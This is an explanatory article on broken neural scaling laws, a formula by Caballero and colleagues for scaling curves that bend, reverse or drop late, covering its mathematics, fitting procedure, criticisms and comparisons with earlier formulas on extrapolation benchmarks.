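# Broken neural scaling laws: a formula for scaling curves that bend, reverse or jump

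## Scaling laws and the curves that earlier formulas could not fit

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) is a formula for how a neural network's performance changes as the scale of its training increases. Scale can mean the number of training examples, the number of adjustable parameters in the network, or the compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger proposed the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It smoothly joins several simple curves into one that can bend, reverse direction or drop after a long flat stretch.

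Caballero and three colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 26 October 2022. They also presented a poster at a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference. The poster's abstract covered vision, language, image generation, arithmetic and reinforcement learning. When they published the paper at ICLR 2023, another leading conference, the list also included robotics, molecules and computer programming, among other things. They kept adding material, and the seventeenth and last revision is dated 24 July 2023.

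### Power laws and the point of extrapolating

A scaling law relates a measure of performance to a quantity that someone increases. The measure is usually an error rate or a loss (a score for how far a model's predictions are from the right answers), so lower is better. Most scaling laws are power laws of the form y = b·x^(−c), where x is the scale, y is the error or loss, b sets the height of the curve and c sets how quickly it falls.

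Suppose an image classifier gets 40% of its answers wrong after 1,000 training examples, 20% after 10,000 and 10% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error, which makes c about 0.30. On ordinary axes, these points fall steeply and then level off. On a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies by a fixed factor, they lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.30. A researcher can extend that line to predict 5% error at a million examples and 2.5% at ten million without doing either training run.

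*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the performance of language models improves smoothly and predictably with model size, data and compute. This predictability is useful because large experiments take so much compute. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) used about 25,000 hours on Google's AI chips to produce 20 curves for machine translation, each with ten dataset sizes. The largest dataset had 512 million sentence pairs, while other researchers had already trained a translation system on 25 billion. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues argued that nobody can compare designs by experiment at that scale.

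Mistakes in extrapolation can also lead developers to train models badly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*, several early language models were under-trained as a result, and a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and Cho's team attribute much of the unreliability of small experiments to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, but they got an accurate one with 256. A ragged curve from small models is therefore weak evidence on its own that a power law has failed.

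### The earlier formulas, M1 to M4

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, sorted the existing formulas into three families, M1 to M3, and added a fourth of their own. Caballero and colleagues kept these labels and compared their formula against all four. The original papers use different letters for the same constants. Here b and c keep the meanings given above, and a is the floor.

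M1 is the plain power law. Its error approaches zero as x grows, which real tasks rarely allow because some images are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. M2 adds a floor, a, to give y = a + b·x^(−c). If the classifier above had a floor of 4%, its errors would be 44%, 24%, 14%, 9% and 6.5% as the data grew from a thousand to ten million examples. A plain power law through the first two points would give 3.9% at ten million, which is below the floor.

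Even when a formula includes a floor, a good fit does not guarantee a good forecast. Alabdulmohsin and his co-authors trained an image model on growing subsets of 300 million pictures and fitted M2 to its error on a separate task. The best-fitting exponent was about 0.24, but the exponent that best predicted performance beyond a billion examples seen was 0.40. Ten times more data removes about 42% of the error above the floor with the first exponent and 60% with the second, although the two curves almost coincided over the range used for fitting.

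M3 covers two formulas. One comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers*, in which Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found a scaling curve that was straight on log-log axes over more than two orders of magnitude of compute and flattened at both ends. They fitted the high-compute end with a floor, a. At the low-compute end, their smallest model did better than a power law predicts, because even a trivial strategy, such as always guessing the most common category, gets some answers right. They therefore added a shift s to the scale x, giving y = a + b·(x + s)^(−c). While x is much smaller than s, x + s hardly changes and the log-log curve stays flat.

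Bansal and colleagues instead used y = b·(1/x + s)^c, where s, unlike in the Zhai version, represents the model's limited capacity and flattens the curve when data is plentiful. The BNSL paper gives the Zhai version in its text but a Bansal version, with a floor added, in its table of formulas. The M3 scores in its main vision and language comparisons came from Alabdulmohsin's team, whose M3 is the Bansal form, so they provide little evidence about the Zhai version, which was designed for a flat start.

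A problem with M2 motivated M4. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% of the labels in a simple classification task, so they knew the best achievable error exactly. As the data grew, a standard statistical classifier first did little better than guessing, then improved quickly, and finally settled into a power law. M2 extrapolated well only if they discarded the data from before the power-law stage.

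They wanted a formula that starts at the random-guessing level, ends as a power law with a floor, and contains M2 as a special case. Writing y₀ for the error of random guessing, they arrived at

(y − a) / (y₀ − y)^α = b·x^(−c).

The new constant α controls how long the curve clings to y₀. Setting α to zero makes the denominator equal to 1 and gives back M2. For most other values there is no tidy expression for y, so one has to define the curve through its inverse, which gives the scale x needed to reach a chosen error y:

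x = [(y − a) / (b·(y₀ − y)^α)]^(−1/c).

### Curves that reverse and curves that drop late

These formulas had particular trouble fitting two shapes. One is double descent, in which test error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as scale grows. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, trained to translate. They trained networks that differed only in width on 160,000 German-English sentences and, separately, on a sample of 200,000 English-French ones. The error on new sentences fell, rose and fell again as the networks got wider, even though the researchers had added no noise to the training data.

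The peak comes where a model is only just large enough to fit its training set. Their informal explanation is that a model of this size has effectively one way to fit all the examples, and forcing it to fit even the errors and oddities ruins what it has learned about everything else. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same examples, and training tends to find one that still works well on new data. Extra data can hurt for the same reason. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the peak moves to larger model sizes, and for some sizes 18,000 training sentences gave a worse result than 4,000.

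Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2018, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades, to work by Opper. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the Nakkiran work, reports that it appears when developers neither use regularization (penalties that discourage over-complicated fits) nor stop training early.

The other difficult shape is a delayed drop. Caballero and colleagues found one when they trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers, on training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Individual runs were noisy, so they averaged more than a thousand at each dataset size, each with a different random starting point. The averaged curve falls slowly at first and much faster after about 415 examples. On linear axes, it bends downwards into the drop and then bends the other way as it levels out, with an inflection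 point where the bending changes direction.

Such shapes are much more common in downstream performance than in upstream performance. Upstream performance is measured on the training objective, using held-back data of the same kind, and it tends to improve smoothly as models scale. Downstream performance is measured on other tasks that the model meets later. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study of language models and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The other 28 included curves that reversed, improved suddenly or got steadily worse, and some that were too noisy to classify or had no trend. The shape also depended on how the task was set up. The same common-sense question test gave a reversing curve for one research group and a clean scaling law for another, though their set-ups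 differed in details as small as the number of answer choices.

Upstream curves can bend without reversing. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026), the loss on held-out data has one log-log slope across the smallest datasets and a different one across the largest, so no single straight line fits it. When the same study varied the number of parameters instead, an ordinary power law with a floor fit best.

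### What the derivatives rule out

Fitting M1, M2 or M3 more carefully would not help with either awkward shape, and a little calculus shows why. A curve that reverses must have a slope, y′, that changes sign. A curve with an inflection point must have a curvature, y″, that changes sign. With all the constants positive, or the shift zero, the derivatives are:

| Formula | Slope y′ | Curvature y″ |
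|---|---|---|
| M1: b·x^(−c) | −bc·x^(−c−1) | bc(c+1)·x^(−c−2) |
| M2: a + b·x^(−c) | same as M1 | same as M1 |
| M3, Zhai and colleagues: a + b·(x+s)^(−c) | −bc·(x+s)^(−c−1) | bc(c+1)·(x+s)^(−c−2) |
| M3, Bansal and colleagues: b·(1/x+s)^c | −bc·x^(−2)·(1/x+s)^(c−1) | bc·x^(−3)·(1/x+s)^(c−2)·[(c+1)/x + 2s] |

Every slope in the table is negative at every scale and every curvature is positive, so the curves can only fall, and they fall less and less steeply. This includes the Zhai version of M3. It starts flat on a log-log plot, which stretches out the region near zero, but on ordinary axes it is steepest at the beginning and has no plateau followed by a drop.

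M4 has an inflection point whenever c is larger than α. For example, with a floor of 0, a starting level of 1, α = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the formula becomes y = 1/(1 + x²). This curve starts flat, bends downwards until x is about 0.58, and bends upwards after that. M4 cannot reverse, because as the error falls from y₀ towards the floor, the scale in the inverse formula can only rise, so each error level belongs to exactly one scale. A double-descent curve passes through some error levels three times. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, also report that M4 can express the flat start and the inflection but not double descent.

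The abstract of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is therefore too broad. It lists the sharp inflection points of arithmetic among the behaviors that "other functional forms are incapable of expressing", but the paper's own comparison of the formulas makes an exception for M4. The claim is true of all four rival formulas for reversals, but of only three for inflection points. Whether BNSL beats M4 on a delayed drop can't be determined by calculus, only by comparing how accurate they are.

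### Precursors

Astrophysicists had already joined power laws smoothly, using functions called smoothly broken power laws. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this and also credit an equation from research on language models.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied models that had first trained on ordinary text and then trained further on a limited amount of Python code. Models that trained on the code alone stopped improving with size once the code ran out. The pre-trained ones kept improving, but along a shallower line. In their discussion section the team suggested a formula for the overall loss L:

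L ≈ [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/(k·D_F^α·N^β)]^(α_D).

N is the number of parameters, D_F is the amount of Python, and the other symbols are constants. (This α is unrelated to the one in M4.) With the amount of Python held fixed, the two terms in the bracket shrink at different rates as the model grows. The exponent of N is about 0.74 in the first term, going by Kaplan's language-model results, and 0.38 in the second. The first term dominates in small models and the second in large ones, so the log-log slope falls by roughly half somewhere in between, which makes the curve a broken power law with one break and no floor.

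The equation is a limited precursor to the broken neural scaling law. Both of its terms shrink as N grows, so the loss can never rise, which rules out double descent. The faster-shrinking term always dominates first, so the curve can become shallower but never steeper, which rules out a late drop. Hernandez and colleagues never fitted the equation to data. They derived it by substituting their own law for the value of pre-training, measured in extra Python data, into Kaplan's earlier law for models trained from scratch, and they called it a "potential" unified law.

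## The formula and how it is fitted

The broken neural scaling law starts from M2, the power law with a floor, and multiplies its falling part by one extra factor for each break, a place where the log-log slope changes:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the factors for all n breaks. With no breaks, there are no factors to multiply by, so the formula is M2.

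| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the floor, which y approaches as x grows without limit |
| b | the height of the curve |
| c₀ | the steepness of the first segment, whose log-log slope is −c₀ |
| cᵢ | the change in steepness at break i (a negative value makes the curve fall more slowly, or rise) |
| dᵢ | the scale at which break i occurs |
| fᵢ | the sharpness constant of break i (a small value means an abrupt break) |

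The formula has three constants plus three more for each break, so it has six with one break and nine with two. For comparison, M2 has three and M4 has five. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict a robot's surroundings, uses the one-break version with training compute as x and lists all six constants for each of two datasets. If a curve starts flat because the model is guessing at random, c₀ is zero and b is the random-guessing error minus the floor.

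### Why each factor bends the line

Taking logarithms of both sides, with a set to zero, turns the product into a sum:

log y = log b − c₀·log x − Σᵢ cᵢ·fᵢ·log(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))

The first two terms describe a straight line on log-log axes with slope −c₀. Each break adds a term, −cᵢ·fᵢ·log(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)). When x is far below dᵢ, (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so the logarithm is also close to zero and the line continues almost unchanged. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 hardly matters, and the logarithm is close to (1/fᵢ)·log(x/dᵢ). Multiplying by −cᵢ·fᵢ cancels the fᵢ and leaves −cᵢ·log(x/dᵢ), a straight line with slope −cᵢ.

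The slopes therefore add up, so the curve has slope −(c₀ + c₁) after one break and −(c₀ + c₁ + c₂) after two. As Lee and colleagues point out, a segment rises when this running total of the c's is negative. If the floor is not zero, the same applies to y − a.

fᵢ affects only how gradually the curve changes from one segment to the next, because it cancels out of the segments' slopes. Half of the change in slope has happened by x = dᵢ. For the change to go from 10% to 90% complete, scale must increase by a factor of 81^fᵢ, which is 81 when fᵢ is 1 and 1.55 when fᵢ is 0.1.

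### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

Double descent needs two breaks. Take a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −0.8 and c₂ = 1.0, with breaks at 100 and 1,000 so sharp that they are practically corners:

| Range of x | Total of the c's | Log-log slope | y at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 and 0.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.1 and about 0.20 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.7 | −0.7 | about 0.20 and about 0.04 |

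Someone with data only up to 1,000 would see one break. A formula fitted to that data would continue the rise and predict an error of about 0.40 at 10,000, ten times too high. Lee and colleagues consider this a weakness of BNSL, because most rising curves eventually turn down again.

The sharpness of the breaks also matters a great deal here. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities that vary at once, and reports that reversals always seem to follow a plain sum of power laws. For the upturn in the example above, such a sum would be y = x^(−0.5) + 0.025·x^0.3, which is a one-break BNSL whose sharpness parameter f must equal 1 divided by the size of the slope change, or 1.25.

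A bend that broad almost removes the dip. The error is 0.200 at x = 100, falls to a minimum of 0.194 near x = 190, and rises to 0.231 at x = 1,000 if the second break stays sharp. If the observation holds generally, the slopes on either side of an upturn determine its sharpness, and fitting the sharpness separately only adds a source of error.

### A flat start and then a drop

The effect of f is easiest to see with one break, a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. The formula becomes y = (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−f), and both versions below approach the same line, y = d/x, as x grows.

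| x | y when f = 1 | y when f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| d | 0.500 | 0.933 |
| 2d | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 10d | 0.091 | 0.100 |

With f = 1, the error has fallen by a third when x reaches half of d. With f = 0.1, the error has barely fallen by that point, but it falls by nearly half between d and 2d.

Only the second curve has an inflection point on ordinary axes. The curvature y″ has the same sign as 2·(x/d)^(1/f) − (1/f − 1). Near x = 0 the first term vanishes, so the curve bends downwards there only if f is below 1. With f = 0.1, the inflection point is at about x = 1.16d. With f = 1, the curvature is positive everywhere. Other positive values of c₁ move the inflection point, but the condition on f stays the same.

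BNSL with one break reduces exactly to the Zhai version of M3 when c₀ = 0 and f = 1. With c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, f = 0.5 and d = 1, it is 1/(1 + x²), the curve used earlier as an example of M4. When c₀ is zero, one-break BNSL has five free constants, the same number as M4, so any advantage over M4 on a delayed drop has to come from the exact shape of the bend.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* tests whether f needs to be a free parameter. The task was sparse parity, in which a network sees 40 bits and must determine whether an even or odd number of a particular four are on. Performance does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. When Caballero and colleagues fixed f at 1, the fit and the extrapolation were poor in one region of the plot, and letting f vary corrected both.

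### Finding the constants

An appendix to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* describes a two-stage procedure for fitting the formula. A grid search tries many combinations of values for the constants and keeps the one with the smallest error on the data. A nonlinear least-squares routine then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together until the error stops falling.

The routine needs a good starting point because it only accepts changes that improve the fit. It can settle on a break at the wrong scale if every small adjustment makes the fit worse. Searching a grid of starting values reduces this risk, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten candidate values per constant would make a million combinations for one break and a billion for two.

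Both stages minimize the average squared difference between log(y + 1) and log(ŷ + 1), where ŷ is the formula's prediction. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm stable when y is close to zero, but it also makes misses at low error rates count for much less. For example, predicting 0.02 when the true value is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of two, but the logarithms differ by only 0.010, compared with 0.065 when the prediction is 0.6 and the true value is 0.5.

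The fitting loss adds 1 to each value before taking its logarithm, but the paper's measure of extrapolation error, root mean squared log error (RMSLE), does not. Caballero and his co-authors therefore minimized a different quantity from the one they reported. In their 2026 paper they replaced the 1 with 10^(−16), which makes the two quantities practically the same. They also added a penalty on large exponents and ran each fit from 20 random starting points.

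The number of breaks, n, can't be adjusted gradually like the other constants. The appendix suggests setting aside the few largest-scale points in the fitting data, fitting the rest with different values of n, and choosing the n whose fit best predicts the points set aside. The final extrapolation is tested on separate points at still larger scales.

An analyst can use the same method to decide how much early data to discard, which the appendix calls cropping. Suppose a curve has a very sharp break followed by a very smooth one. Soon after the sharp break, the data follow a new line, and the points before the break may give no information about that line. An analyst who cares only about extrapolation can drop those points and fit six constants instead of nine.

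Cropping isn't always right. In one of the paper's examples, on distillation (training one model to imitate another), only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the forecast has to use the points before the break as well.

### How much freedom this leaves

The analyst chooses the number of breaks (n), the crop point, how many points to set aside and the grid of starting values, so two people could follow the appendix faithfully and get different forecasts from the same data. The appendix describes its validation method as "one way" to choose n, and it sets aside "the last few" points without specifying how many.

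The problem is worse when data are scarce. Published results for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cover eight model sizes. Caballero and his co-authors fitted the seven smallest and held out the largest. A one-break curve has six constants, so they had only one more data point than constants. Setting aside even two of the seven points to choose n would have left five points to fit six constants.

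Another plot in the paper covers only four context lengths (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and at least one is held out. The remaining points, at most three, can't determine six constants unless the analyst fixes some of them in advance. A good forecast here is weak evidence for the formula, because many other one-break curves would fit the same points equally well but give different forecasts. The paper acknowledges that a small sample may not be enough, and that organizations with more compute have an advantage in collecting more points.

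Simpler formulas have a similar problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a standard five-constant law, the sum of a power law in parameters, a power law in data and a floor, to four published sets of training runs. They used the usual method, which starts a local search from each point on a grid. They then looked for other values for the constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the dataset.

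Part of that spread came from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best achievable. But better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei did not test BNSL, but it is fitted by the same kind of procedure and has more constants, so there is little reason to expect its forecasts to be less ambiguous.

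Caballero and his co-authors described how they optimized their fits and provided their analysis code, which makes them more open about their methods than many researchers in the field. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 23 did not describe how they optimized their fits and only 19 came with analysis code.

### Can the formula fit anything?

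One objection to the formula is that a curve with enough segments can follow any data. A commenter on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a post about a podcast interview with Caballero, wrote that the formula "appears overparameterized without causal justification".

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable well. A 2026 paper by the same authors makes this precise. In logarithmic form, each break acts like one unit in a neural network with a single hidden layer, and a standard theorem shows that such networks can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. With enough breaks, BNSL can therefore approximate any continuous positive curve over such a range as closely as desired.

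"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" argues that the formula should be judged by how well it extrapolates, not how well it fits, and that real curves often need few breaks. Extrapolation is the right test, because a formula that merely traced the noise in its fitting data would usually go wrong beyond them. Accurate forecasts from one or two breaks would therefore be evidence for BNSL, but only for the version with a small, fixed number of breaks. The paper also states a "relatively high probability" that smoothly broken power laws are the true form of many, perhaps all, neural scaling curves. Without a limit on the number of breaks, no positive continuous curve could count against that claim.

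Their later paper, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, suggests that constraints matter more for extrapolation than flexibility does. It compares four formulas that can all approximate the same set of curves. The formula closest to the original BNSL, which extends it to several variables but adds no further structure, extrapolated best on 9% of image tasks and none of the language tasks. The most constrained formula, which builds in rules such as the link between sharpness and slope at a reversal, extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks.

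### A description without a mechanism

The commenter was also right that the formula doesn't explain what causes a break. The constant d₁ marks where the break happened, but nothing in the formula explains why it happened there or why the slope changed by c₁. Caballero and his co-authors chose the form because it fit the shapes they saw, and did not derive it from how networks learn. Without a mechanism, the formula gives no reason to expect a break that has left no trace in the data so far.

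Some theoretical work derives changes of slope from first principles, in models simple enough to solve. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives an approximate sum of power laws for the loss. In its model, learning new features during training improves the exponent on hard tasks but not on easy ones. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) gives explicit crossover points between scaling regimes for a model that combines randomly chosen features of its input. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model losses with a floor plus two power laws in compute. It cites a 2024 analysis by Paquette and colleagues in which even a simplified model of training requires a formula of this kind.

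These sums cover only part of what BNSL can express. When every term falls with scale, their curves, like those of the equation by Hernandez and colleagues, can neither reverse nor steepen. The bend is also very gradual when the exponents are close. If the exponents differ by 0.2, f is 5, and scale must grow 3.5-billion-fold for the slope to go from 10% to 90% of its total change.

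## How well the formula extrapolates

The main test of BNSL uses a benchmark of 92 curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released along with M4. Each curve shows how performance changes with the number of training examples. For each one, Caballero and his co-authors fitted the formula to the results from the smaller datasets and compared its forecasts with the results from the larger ones.

Seventy-two of the curves come from image classification. They cover six models, three architectures in two sizes each, trained on increasingly large subsets of 300 million images. Each model then classified images from ImageNet, Birds 200, CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 after seeing 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. The other 20 curves come from language: five from machine translation, five from language modeling and ten from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

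The score is RMSLE, the square root of the average of (log y − log ŷ)² over the held-out points. When it is small, it is roughly the typical miss as a fraction of the true value, so 0.03 means that forecasts are off by about 3%. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports how often each formula had the lowest score:

| Formula | Vision curves (of 72) | Language curves (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 (2.78%) | 2 (10%) |
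| M2 | 3 (4.17%) | 1 (5%) |
| M3 | 7 (9.72%) | 2 (10%) |
| M4 | 10 (13.89%) | 0 |
| BNSL | 50 (69.44%) | 15 (75%) |

### The size of the wins and losses

One of BNSL's clearest wins came on a large residual network (an older type of image model) tested on ImageNet with 10 examples per category. BNSL scored 0.0067 and M4, the runner-up, scored 0.0306. If the true error rate were 30%, a typical BNSL forecast would miss by 0.2 percentage points and a typical M4 forecast by 0.9.

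One of BNSL's clearest losses was on an MLP-mixer, another type of image model, tested on Caltech101 with 25 examples per category. BNSL scored 0.193, the worst of the five formulas, while the plain power law M1 scored 0.083. BNSL also came last on a BIG-Bench task about converting units, with one worked example in the prompt, scoring 0.0107 against 0.0015 for M3.

Counting wins ignores how large each win or loss was. On Caltech101, BNSL's error was 0.110 higher than the best formula's, a gap more than four times its winning margin on ImageNet. BNSL's win on one CIFAR-100 curve, with an error of 0.0214 against 0.0219, counts as much as the ImageNet win.

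BNSL's success also varied by dataset. It was best on 16 of the 18 Birds curves and 15 of the 18 ImageNet curves, but on only 11 for CIFAR-100 and 8 for Caltech101. Five MLP-mixer curves on Caltech101 account for about 41% of BNSL's total error across all 72 vision curves.

The mean of the published scores shows the margin more fairly than the count of wins. On the vision curves, BNSL's mean RMSLE is 0.0316 and M4's is 0.0415, so BNSL's error is about a quarter lower. The count also understates M4's performance, because 13.89% is the share of curves on which M4 was the best of five formulas. Compared with BNSL alone, M4 did better on 17 of the 72 curves, or 24%.

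Caballero and his co-authors think, "from eyeballing" the plots, that the forecasts on Caltech101 and BIG-Bench were poor because the largest fitted dataset was near or before a break and there were too few points to tell a real break from noise. This is plausible, because a formula that can bend may fit a bend to noise and then extrapolate in the wrong direction, while M1 can only continue a straight line. But the explanation relies on seeing the whole curve. Someone making a real forecast would not know that a break was close, so they could not tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

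### The wider collection of plots

The paper also shows BNSL extrapolating in more than two dozen other settings. The reinforcement-learning plots include AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learning Connect Four as its compute, training data or parameters increase. Another plot covers RLHF, a method that trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It shows how people's ratings of the models' helpfulness change with the number of parameters.

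Every plot has at least one held-out point, but most don't compare BNSL with another formula. One exception is a pair of curves for image models that used their compute as efficiently as possible. On the first curve, BNSL scored 0.0088 and M3 scored 0.0147. On the second, they scored 0.0054 and 0.0057, a difference far smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 0.0035. For most of the other plots, a good forecast shows that BNSL can work in that setting, but a simpler formula might have worked too.

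The double-descent plots are different because the curves of M1 to M4 can't change direction. Extrapolating these plots was still easier than it sounds. In the plot where a translation model's width increases, the fit to the smaller models already contains both breaks, so BNSL only had to extend the final descent, not predict that the error would rise or when it would fall again.

The GPT-3 and context-length plots have very few points for the number of constants in the formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* presents the GPT-3 tasks as examples where seven points were enough, and states that many other GPT-3 tasks were too noisy and would need considerably more. Because these tasks are a selection, they show that the formula can extrapolate from so few points, but not how often it does.

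The most striking extrapolation is to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Caballero and his co-authors fitted BNSL to the losses of models trained with less than 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The fitted curve passed close to GPT-4's loss on the same code.

This single held-out point on a smooth curve can't show whether BNSL is better than simpler formulas such as M2. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had already predicted the same point accurately with M2, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. BNSL extrapolated about ten times further, but the BNSL paper does not show how accurate M2 would have been over the same distance.

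### An independent comparison

Lee and colleagues tested M1 to M4 and BNSL on the same 92 curves and on three other collections. The first, ColPret, supplied 192 curves of language-model loss or perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) against the amount of text processed in training. The second had 16 double-descent curves. The third had 24 curves from small language models of different widths. The language average below includes these 24 curves.

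They also introduced a Bayesian method, which starts with assumptions about which curves are likely and updates them with the data. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves by joining randomly chosen segments and adding noise. Falling segments followed M3 or M4, and rising ones followed an S-shaped curve. They then trained a transformer to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given a real curve, the transformer produces a range of likely continuations in one step, without fitting a formula or choosing a number of breaks.

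| Average RMSLE | M4 | BNSL | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| Language | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
| ColPret | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| Double descent | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

BNSL has almost no advantage over M4 on vision and a small one on language. On double descent, its error is about half of M4's, as the mathematics would suggest. On ColPret, its error is more than twice M4's and the highest of the five formulas, above even M1's 0.0732. Lee and colleagues don't explain this result. One likely reason is that most loss curves bend little, so BNSL's extra constants mainly let it fit noise.

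The Bayesian method beat BNSL on all four averages. Part of its advantage on double descent comes from predicting that a rise at the end of the fitted data will turn into a fall, where BNSL would continue the rise. The network learns to predict this because every rise in its artificial training data eventually ends in a fall. When the researchers removed rising segments from the training data, the method's error on double descent increased from 0.033 to 0.051, slightly worse than BNSL's.

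The network therefore had prior knowledge of typical curve shapes that BNSL lacked. Lee and colleagues adjusted the artificial curves by hand until they looked like real ones from various fields, and they included the down-up-down shape specifically to represent double descent. The comparison is good evidence that such knowledge improves forecasts, but weaker evidence of how well the method would do on a kind of curve that nobody has seen before. The method also assumes that a falling trend will continue, and in one double-descent example it failed to predict the rise.

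### Why the two sets of BNSL scores differ

The 2025 scores for BNSL are worse than the original ones on the same benchmark. Averaging the original paper's scores within each group of curves shows by how much:

| Curves | M4 | BNSL, original | BNSL, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (18) | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Birds 200 (18) | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 (18) | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
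| Caltech101 (18) | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| Translation (5) | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| Language modeling (5) | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
| BIG-Bench (10) | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |

The table has only one column for M4 because its averages in the two papers agree to within 0.0001. The data and held-out points must therefore be essentially the same, so the difference in BNSL's results probably comes from how it was fitted. BNSL beats M4 in all seven groups with the original fits, but in only three with the later ones.

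Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that they obtained code from the BNSL authors and made minor changes for stability. The code had no rule for choosing how many breaks to use, whether to crop (discard early data) or where to crop. They asked for clarification and received no reply, so they built four versions from the BNSL paper's description.

The versions differed in whether they cropped and in whether they chose the number of breaks by testing on the last 10% of the fitted points or only the final point. On double descent, the average error ranged from 0.0379 to 0.0987 depending on these choices. Cropping raised the error on vision from 0.0406 to 0.0576 when the last 10% served as the test. The main results use the last 10% and no cropping. Testing on the final point did better on language and double descent, but some of its language fits failed.

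The original researchers may have been better at fitting their own formula, or they may have made choices for individual curves that happened to suit the held-out points, which is an easy mistake without a fixed rule. No published work establishes which explanation is right. Either way, the 2025 scores are a better guide to what an outsider can expect from following the paper, though the original scores may show what the formula can do when experts fit it.

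*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) also had to change the published method. It fitted one-break BNSL to the loss recorded at every step of language-model training to measure when improvement slows down. Noise made the original fitting code severely unstable. After the researchers smoothed the curves and fitted the constants on log-log axes, the constants typically varied by only about 1%. This shows that BNSL can reliably locate a break in dense, smoothed data, but it does not test extrapolation.

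### Later tests and a successor

*RoboJEPA* provides a small independent test on new data. The researchers fitted four formulas to the prediction errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion, using recordings from a real robot (DROID) and simulated kitchens (RoboCasa).

| Forecast error, in thousandths | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
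| M2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| BNSL, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unified neural scaling law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL halved M2's error, so allowing for a bend clearly helped. But the second-order power law did even better, with four constants instead of six. It is E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), where C is compute and E is the floor. Its log-log slope changes steadily with scale, without a break. With the constants fitted to DROID, the slope of the part above the floor goes from about −0.14 at the smallest training compute to −0.53 at the largest. The researchers chose this formula because it had the lowest error on the held-out models, so its lead may somewhat overstate how well it extrapolates.

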